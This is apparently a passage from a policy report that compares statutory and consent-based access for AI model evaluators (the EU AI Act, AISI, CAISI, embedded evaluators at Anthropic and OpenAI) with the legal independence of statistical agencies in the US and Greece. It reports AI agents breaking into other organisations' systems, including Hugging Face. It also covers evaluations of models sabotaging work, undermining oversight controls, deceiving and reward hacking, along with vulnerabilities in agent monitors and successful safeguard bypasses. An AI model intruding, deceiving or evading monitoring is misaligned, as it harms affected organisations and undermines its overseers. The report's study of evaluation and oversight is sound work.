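The European Commission holds almost the whole range of powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 begins in August 2027.

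Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. According to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and a panel of independent scientists can ask it to send a request. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test the developer's model. Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that testing has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains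 that developers can be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

Article 92 is the most unusual of the four because it gives a public authority a legal right to examine a commercial AI model. The Commission can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts. It may demand access through the interfaces that software developers use or through other technical means, including source code. The depth of access matters because an evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product may miss what the developer's own staff can see. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft detailed rules also listed access to the computers that host the model and to model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. The final rules took effect on 10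 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they also cover the selection of experts, the developer's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings, and time limits.

The invented example above used the same 3 per cent cap, which deterred the developer only after inspection had raised the chance of detection. The Commission has also tried cheaper ways to raise that chance. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Hiding a test result from an inspector may be easier than preventing an employee who knows about it from reporting it.

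The Commission sent requests under Article 91 within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents about these incidents, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

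This sequence is good evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, though it comes at third hand and does not show what was missing. The law is also unclear on whether a company must answer such requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules on AI systems, a company need not reply to a simple request, but it can be fined if it replies and misleads the Commission. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, which happened while the companies were testing their models. Its duties apply to developers that place models on the EU market, and a model can do harm in a laboratory before anybody sells it. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab48, 2026).

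A Commission spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). But the Commission was still building its own secure environments for evaluating the most advanced models (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In mid-October it was also still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information, which do not imply that a company has broken the law. Nobody can say whether these powers will work more like Eurostat's or GAO's until a developer refuses a request or the Commission orders a test that a developer does not want.

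### Smaller penalties in California and New York

American states have focused on requiring AI developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the Act does not require them to use any, and it gives no state body the right to test a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

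California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer stood to gain about as much as the €40 million in the example, a single penalty of this size would not deter it even if detection were certain. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a state lawsuit would damage a company's reputation. These laws therefore work largely through publicity, backed by fines for lying in public.

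### The British proposal

The UK has no equivalent of Article 92. AISI tests models because their developers let it, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks is too weak a basis. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) praises AISI's work and lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, the second being the lack of statutory powers for access to models. According to the report, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a new model before its release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

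Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A right of access would let AISI discover that a company had misjudged a model's safety, but the company could still release it.

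The committee therefore wants a bill in the next parliamentary session that grants powers well beyond access. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access, and any material change would trigger a new assessment. A regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence but would not become the regulator. This separation is relevant to whether such powers would make developers less willing to cooperate with the people who test their models.

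The committee itself raises the problem of jurisdiction. Most of the advanced models are developed by firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament can attach conditions to selling a model in the UK, but a foreign developer that refuses them loses at most its British business. If it values secrecy or speed more than that, it can stay out of Britain or release the model there later than elsewhere. The EU has more leverage because its market is larger. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to regulate, since a ban on sales does little once copies are in circulation. The committee lists safeguards for such irreversible releases as a separate gap.

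The British government backed away from legislating on AI, then moved partly back towards it. In its reply to an earlier committee, it agreed that AI needed its own law and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her successor, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair in September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

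Narayan (2026) told Parliament in October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. He said that this had succeeded and that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Supporters of a statute can argue that a body with a legal right of access would not have needed ministers to spend weeks negotiating to keep it. Opponents can answer that the negotiations worked, and sooner than a bill could have passed.

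Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so the formal reply to this one would be expected in January 2027. Meanwhile, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage their risks. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

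## The case for relying on developers' consent

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street and agreed to let British government experts test their newest models before release. Six months later the government turned this group into AISI and gave it £100 million, according to the Russian news site PulseHub (2025). Parliament had passed no law on the subject. The European Commission, by contrast, could not compel a developer to open a model to testing until August 2026.

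People who favour consent expect this advantage to recur whenever the technology changes. A statute lists the kinds of evidence that mattered when legislators drafted it, and amending it can take years, whereas two willing parties can rewrite an agreement in weeks. OpenAI says it has used outside evaluators since GPT-4, when they tested early saved copies of models before launch. By 2026 evaluators were also studying agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that developers were running inside their own companies. A law limited to tests before public release would not have covered that work.

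A willing developer can also supply a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, so that the evaluator learns what the model could do if someone got past them. Its engineers can explain why a test failed or point to a log the evaluator did not know about. Consent offers less of an advantage now that the AI Act lets the Commission demand source code. But a company can comply with such a demand without offering any explanation, leaving the inspectors to work out alone what the code does.

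Early access may also help with recruitment, since few employers other than the developers can offer unreleased models to study. PulseHub reports that AISI hired prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government at below private-sector salaries. Neither account shows that access attracted them.

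Developers agree to testing because they gain from it. Outside testers find faults before customers do, and a company that submits its models looks more responsible than one that refuses. The company has to weigh these gains against the delay, the risk that secrets leak, and the embarrassment of a bad result. The developer that expects the worst result therefore has the most reason to refuse, which is the main weakness of testing by consent. Competition partly offsets this weakness, because a developer that declines when all its rivals have accepted will look as if it has something to hide.

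The United States has come close to that position. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that with these five, every major American developer takes part. The companies had a reason to sign besides goodwill, since reports had appeared the day before that the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models. Anthropic kept its agreement even though the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk and two lawsuits were still unresolved. Perhaps a testing agreement can survive a bad relationship with the government, or perhaps Anthropic could not risk making it worse.

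### How an agreement works

The developer and the evaluator first agree on the scope, meaning which models or documents the evaluator will examine and for which dangers. The scope can be as narrow as one chapter. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had a much wider scope for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions.

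The developer then hands over the material. In the four-company exercise, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An evaluator can sometimes tell from this reasoning whether a model broke a rule by mistake or on purpose. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

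Evaluators usually have little time. The four-company exercise covered one month. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

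An evaluator's contract with the developer determines what the public learns. Reuters, which saw one such contract, reports in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that some bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact passages and the evaluators may challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators at the highest level have similar publication rights and roughly an employee's access.

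Readers cannot tell whether a redacted passage would have changed a report's conclusions. In its four-company report, METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR has seen the missing passages and does not work for the companies.

The developer decides what to do after the evaluator reports, so a finding's effect depends entirely on how cautious the company is or how much it fears publicity.

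### What testing by consent has produced

AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint evaluation in November 2024. They tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with the previous version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports the results. The updated Claude completed 90 per cent of the cyber tasks the testers classed as below expert level, but only 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, but better than them on some questions when given bioinformatics software. The testers also tried to bypass its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused.

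Governments learned from this roughly what the limits of the model's abilities were, and that its safeguards could be beaten. The published results did not show whether Anthropic strengthened those safeguards in response. AISI's later record has the same gap. PulseHub counted 16 models that AISI had tested by January 2025, several before release, but noted that the institute rarely published its results or indicated whether companies had acted on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" and report that its tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point to Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. These facts show that AISI is competent and busy, but give little indication of its effect on developers' decisions.

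CAISI's record is even harder to judge because the centre has stopped publishing reports. The Commerce Department said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

METR publishes more, and its reviews include one clear case of a developer changing a safeguard. In March, METR (2026) reported new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, some of which have since been patched. That month it also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. The order of events suggests that outside review improved what the public was told, but does not prove that the review prompted the changes.

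Two other METR reviews were unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The second came in November, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. METR estimated from interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions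 prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

This is the best evidence that relying on a developer's consent does not have to silence an evaluator, but it comes from a favourable case. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Anthropic also invited METR in, and nobody knows what METR would have found at a developer that had not.

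### The interruption of September 2026

AISI's access depended on companies whose government also had views about who should test their models. The first sign of trouble came when Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, announcing that only a set of US organisations could use it. The Greek news site Enikos reports that Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as soon as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to the model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he added that AISI still saw some of the most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

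On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official justified it by saying that the developers are American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. None of the sources was named, but the request very probably happened, since sources in both governments gave the same account.

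It is less clear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to three that the companies had launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Mint treats the absence of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying. But Anthropic had withheld that model before Politico's report, so this explanation works only if the White House had already made its wishes known. The official's remark about a standing policy suggests that it might have.

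On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI had access to new models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google did not feature in the reported request. His statement therefore does not confirm that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

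Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI may therefore have gone without new models for a longer or shorter time, and for Mythos 5.1 the gap began earlier.

AISI's good relations with the developers did not protect it, because a third party with more influence over them asked them to stop, and they had no legal duty to AISI to cite in reply. The statutory right of access that the Commons committee wants would have created one. It would also have forced two American companies to choose between British law and the wishes of their own government, and they might well have sided with their government.

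According to NDTV Profit, Narayan said access had returned because of talks between ministers and technology executives at a gathering hosted by the King. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

While AISI was losing access, the developers were promising others more access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September both companies and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes the accord's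 call for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This is much less than Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could partner with an auditor without giving it an employee's access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The two companies' published terms differ a good deal.

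| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow investigation only | Needs Anthropic's approval |
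| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, and selects the staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings for the company and the public |

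Anthropic has come closest to carrying out its pledge. The METR team has desks, company hardware and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks but admits that the comparison is imperfect; one difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

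OpenAI's assessors have more specific jobs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them, or their successors, in line with their developer's intentions, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will check whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's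 researchers, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics say this is not the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, found a footnote in which the company concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to admit them voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not met Altman's commitment.

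OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, weeks after Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". One of the two people said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic responded that the report did not fairly describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right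 to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Apollo's terms show how a company can keep control of information without a veto. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This works much like "comply or explain", since OpenAI can refuse but cannot hide its refusal. Readers would still not learn what the employee said.

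Such conversations are useful only if employees feel free to have them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Even if the company is right, some employees may decide that talking to an assessor is not worth the risk.

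A company can also influence its evaluators through money. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements include freedom from financial dependence, and the choice of Accenture fits poorly with that. The company acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

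An evaluator that funds its own work still needs the company to give it access. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, and no law requires OpenAI to renew their access if it dislikes what they publish.

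## Whether independence in law holds under political pressure

A developer that dislikes an outside evaluator's findings can stop giving the evaluator access. Statistics laws are supposed to protect official statisticians from this kind of retaliation. The best test of these laws is what happened when a government disliked a figure or the person who published it.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

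On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported unexpectedly slow employment growth in July and sharply cut its estimates for the previous two months. The BLS routinely revises its estimates as more employers respond. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed that the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". According to Mutikani's *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (2026), he offered no evidence.

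President Biden nominated McEntarfer, but 86 senators voted for her, including JD Vance, now the vice-president. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* notes that her four-year term began in January 2024, so she lost almost two and a half years of it. Unlike the law on the census director, the law that gave her a term did not require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress. Nancy Potok, a former US chief statistician, presented the firing as a sign that administrations may disregard existing safeguards (Potok (2026), in *The Effectiveness of the US Approach to Statistical Agency Progessional Autonomy*). McEntarfer was protected mostly by an expectation that presidents would not use their power to dismiss a commissioner, so the case shows little about whether a stronger clause would have held.

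Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the BLS, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a long-serving deputy commissioner, ran the bureau in the meantime. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47 in a single vote that also covered dozens of other nominees, so the margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him.

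Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, welcomed the appointment because Matsumoto came from inside the bureau and had no record of political writing. He told senators that he would be the only political appointee at the BLS. He also promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research.

### The figures since the dismissal

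The BLS reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, and later a jump in inflation linked to the war with Iran. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published the largest downward revisions to its job figures since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. A government that controlled the employment figures would presumably have made them look better, and Mutikani reports no evidence of manipulation. The new revisions also count against the accusation that McEntarfer rigged hers, since large downward revisions happened again a year after she left. However, Argentina's false inflation figures were only slightly off at first, so one year without evidence of manipulation cannot rule out later interference.

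Lack of money and staff did more visible damage. The BLS collected fewer prices for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect October's household data, so it published no unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history. It also published no monthly inflation rates for October and November. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant by the start of 2026. Most of the jobs it was advertising in August were entry-level.

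The BLS was losing staff as the whole federal workforce shrank. The administration cut more than 264,000 federal positions in its first 18 months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*. The centre, a think tank that opposes the administration's benefit cuts, argues that losing researchers could hide the harm done by the benefit cuts. But the statistical agencies were already weak before Trump returned to office. Potok describes an American Statistical Association project that assessed them in July 2024 and found that most had serious weaknesses in at least one of three areas: professional autonomy, support from the parent department, and money and skilled staff. By December 2025 the project was warning of a "severe decline" in their ability to do their basic work.

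There is less evidence on users' trust. Private economists worried about the reliability of BLS data after the dismissal, but that does not show they stopped using the figures. The association's project also draws on a monthly survey of American adults about federal statistics, which began in June 2025 and had 10,032 respondents by February 2026, or about 1,100 a month. Because only two months of answers predate the dismissal, the survey is better suited to detecting a collapse in trust than a slow decline. Most of the public also has little reason to follow the BLS closely.

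### New rules at the Census Bureau

In 2026 the administration changed rules and committees at the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. The first change concerned privacy. A detailed table for a small village can reveal what a single household told the bureau, so statisticians may make small random changes to the published numbers. Differential privacy, the most mathematical version of this technique, limits how much any one person's answers can alter the probability of any published result. More randomness protects privacy better but makes figures for small places less accurate.

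NPR's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* reports that in June the administration banned a privacy technique the bureau had used for decades. The bureau had to delay some survey results and may publish less about rural communities and other small populations. The law still requires it to keep answers confidential, so it may have to withhold revealing numbers that it cannot blur. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, describes a wider ban on a suite of techniques that includes differential privacy.

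The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior officials, has handled such questions since 2001 and traditionally had no political appointees as permanent members. According to Talking Points Memo, the ban bypassed the committee. A new charter in late July then made the holder of a new political post a co-chair, added other political appointees, and dropped the requirement that the bureau reject political influence.

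On 18 August the bureau released a document about voting by non-citizens. NPR reports that the team behind it had ties to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration, and that data and election experts found its claims questionable. Two former employees told Talking Points Memo that the committee should have reviewed the document but apparently had not. The Commerce Department's revised scientific integrity policy is dated 19 August. The department had removed its ban on political interference, and the policy no longer lists protection from inappropriate influence among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The department did not announce the change.

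The administration has given little public explanation. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Office of Management and Budget immediately answered NPR's request for comment, and the Census Bureau did not respond to Talking Points Memo. A smaller edit to the committee's charter, which deleted the word "equitable", fits Trump's January 2025 order against diversity programmes. Some Republican politicians had attacked differential privacy by claiming that it helped Democrats, which Talking Points Memo says is false. Simson Garfinkel, a former scientist at the bureau, thinks the new charter reflects the administration's view that everything the executive branch does should serve the president's goals.

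Former employees disagree about how much harm the appointees will do. One said that political appointees can bring a fresh perspective and explain an administration's priorities, and that many have had strong scientific backgrounds. Another expected career staff to censor themselves, raising only what the appointees would tolerate. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the committee would have no record of the proposals staff held back.

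The ban is hard to reconcile with the Trust Regulation, in which the Office of Management and Budget left decisions about methods to the statistical agencies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked whether the same office took part in removing the ban on interference. If it did, the statisticians' main protector inside the executive helped weaken their independence. Warren asked for answers by 7 October, but as a member of the minority party she has little power to compel them.

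### Removal protection in US law

The president can dismiss most senior officials for any reason. Congress has tried to protect some of them by allowing dismissal only "for cause", usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reasoning that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the president's.

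In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He told them that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of misconduct. A district court ordered the reinstatement of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, and an appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. According to the majority, the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises part of it. The Court classed the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive.

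That same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The president had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, for cause. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the ruling was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. Texas Standard reports that the vote was five to four and that she can stay in her job until the lower courts resolve the dispute. Her case shows that a statute requiring a reason for dismissal can keep an official in post against a president's wishes, at least for a time, if the courts enforce it.

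The *Slaughter* ruling did not change the labor commissioner's position, because the commissioner already had no legal protection from removal. It matters more for the protections Congress could add. The Court left room to protect the heads of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The BLS might qualify, since it publishes estimates and does not regulate anyone. But the Court also held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The Census Bureau requires households to answer its questions. The Court did not settle whether this counts as executive power, but if judges decided that it did, giving a statistical agency a legal right to data could prevent Congress from protecting the agency's head.

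It also left open how far the president may dismiss lower-ranking officers whom someone else appoints, and the Congressional Research Service thinks it could affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. The administration is already moving to weaken these protections for about 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy. Groshen fears that this group will include statisticians, who she points out do not make policy even though their numbers affect it.

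Congress could still try to protect the figures themselves. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies do their work. A statute that fixed release dates, or required notice before any change of method, would therefore probably survive a legal challenge more easily than one that protected the commissioner from dismissal. Senators can also refuse to confirm a nominee they distrust.

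### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greek law gave statisticians far more protection on paper, and Prévost scored Greece highest of all the OECD countries for formal independence. Yet Greece spent well over a decade prosecuting Andreas Georgiou, the first head of its independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, over the revised deficit figures he published in 2010.

The most serious accusation against Georgiou was that he had inflated Greece's 2009 deficit. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) reports that people close to New Democracy, one of the main Greek parties, believed the higher figure had pushed the country deeper into austerity. Judges cleared him, prosecutors tried again, and in 2019 an appeals council cleared him for the third time.

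A second case concerned who had the right to approve the numbers. A court sentenced him to two years in prison for breach of duty because he had not put the corrected debt and deficit figures for 2006 to 2009 to a vote. Greece had committed itself to the European code of practice, under which the head of a statistical office alone decides on methods and releases. The American Statistical Association (2025), which campaigned for him, argues that he was following that code.

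A court also found Georgiou liable for "simple slander" in 2017. In Greek law this offence covers true statements that damage someone's reputation, as Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023) explains. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2021, but the Greek Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in May 2023.

The breach of duty conviction lasted longer. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial in that case. The government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July. The Greek Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the case and scheduled a hearing for September 2025. In September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the court had annulled his conviction, almost certainly the one for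 breach of duty.

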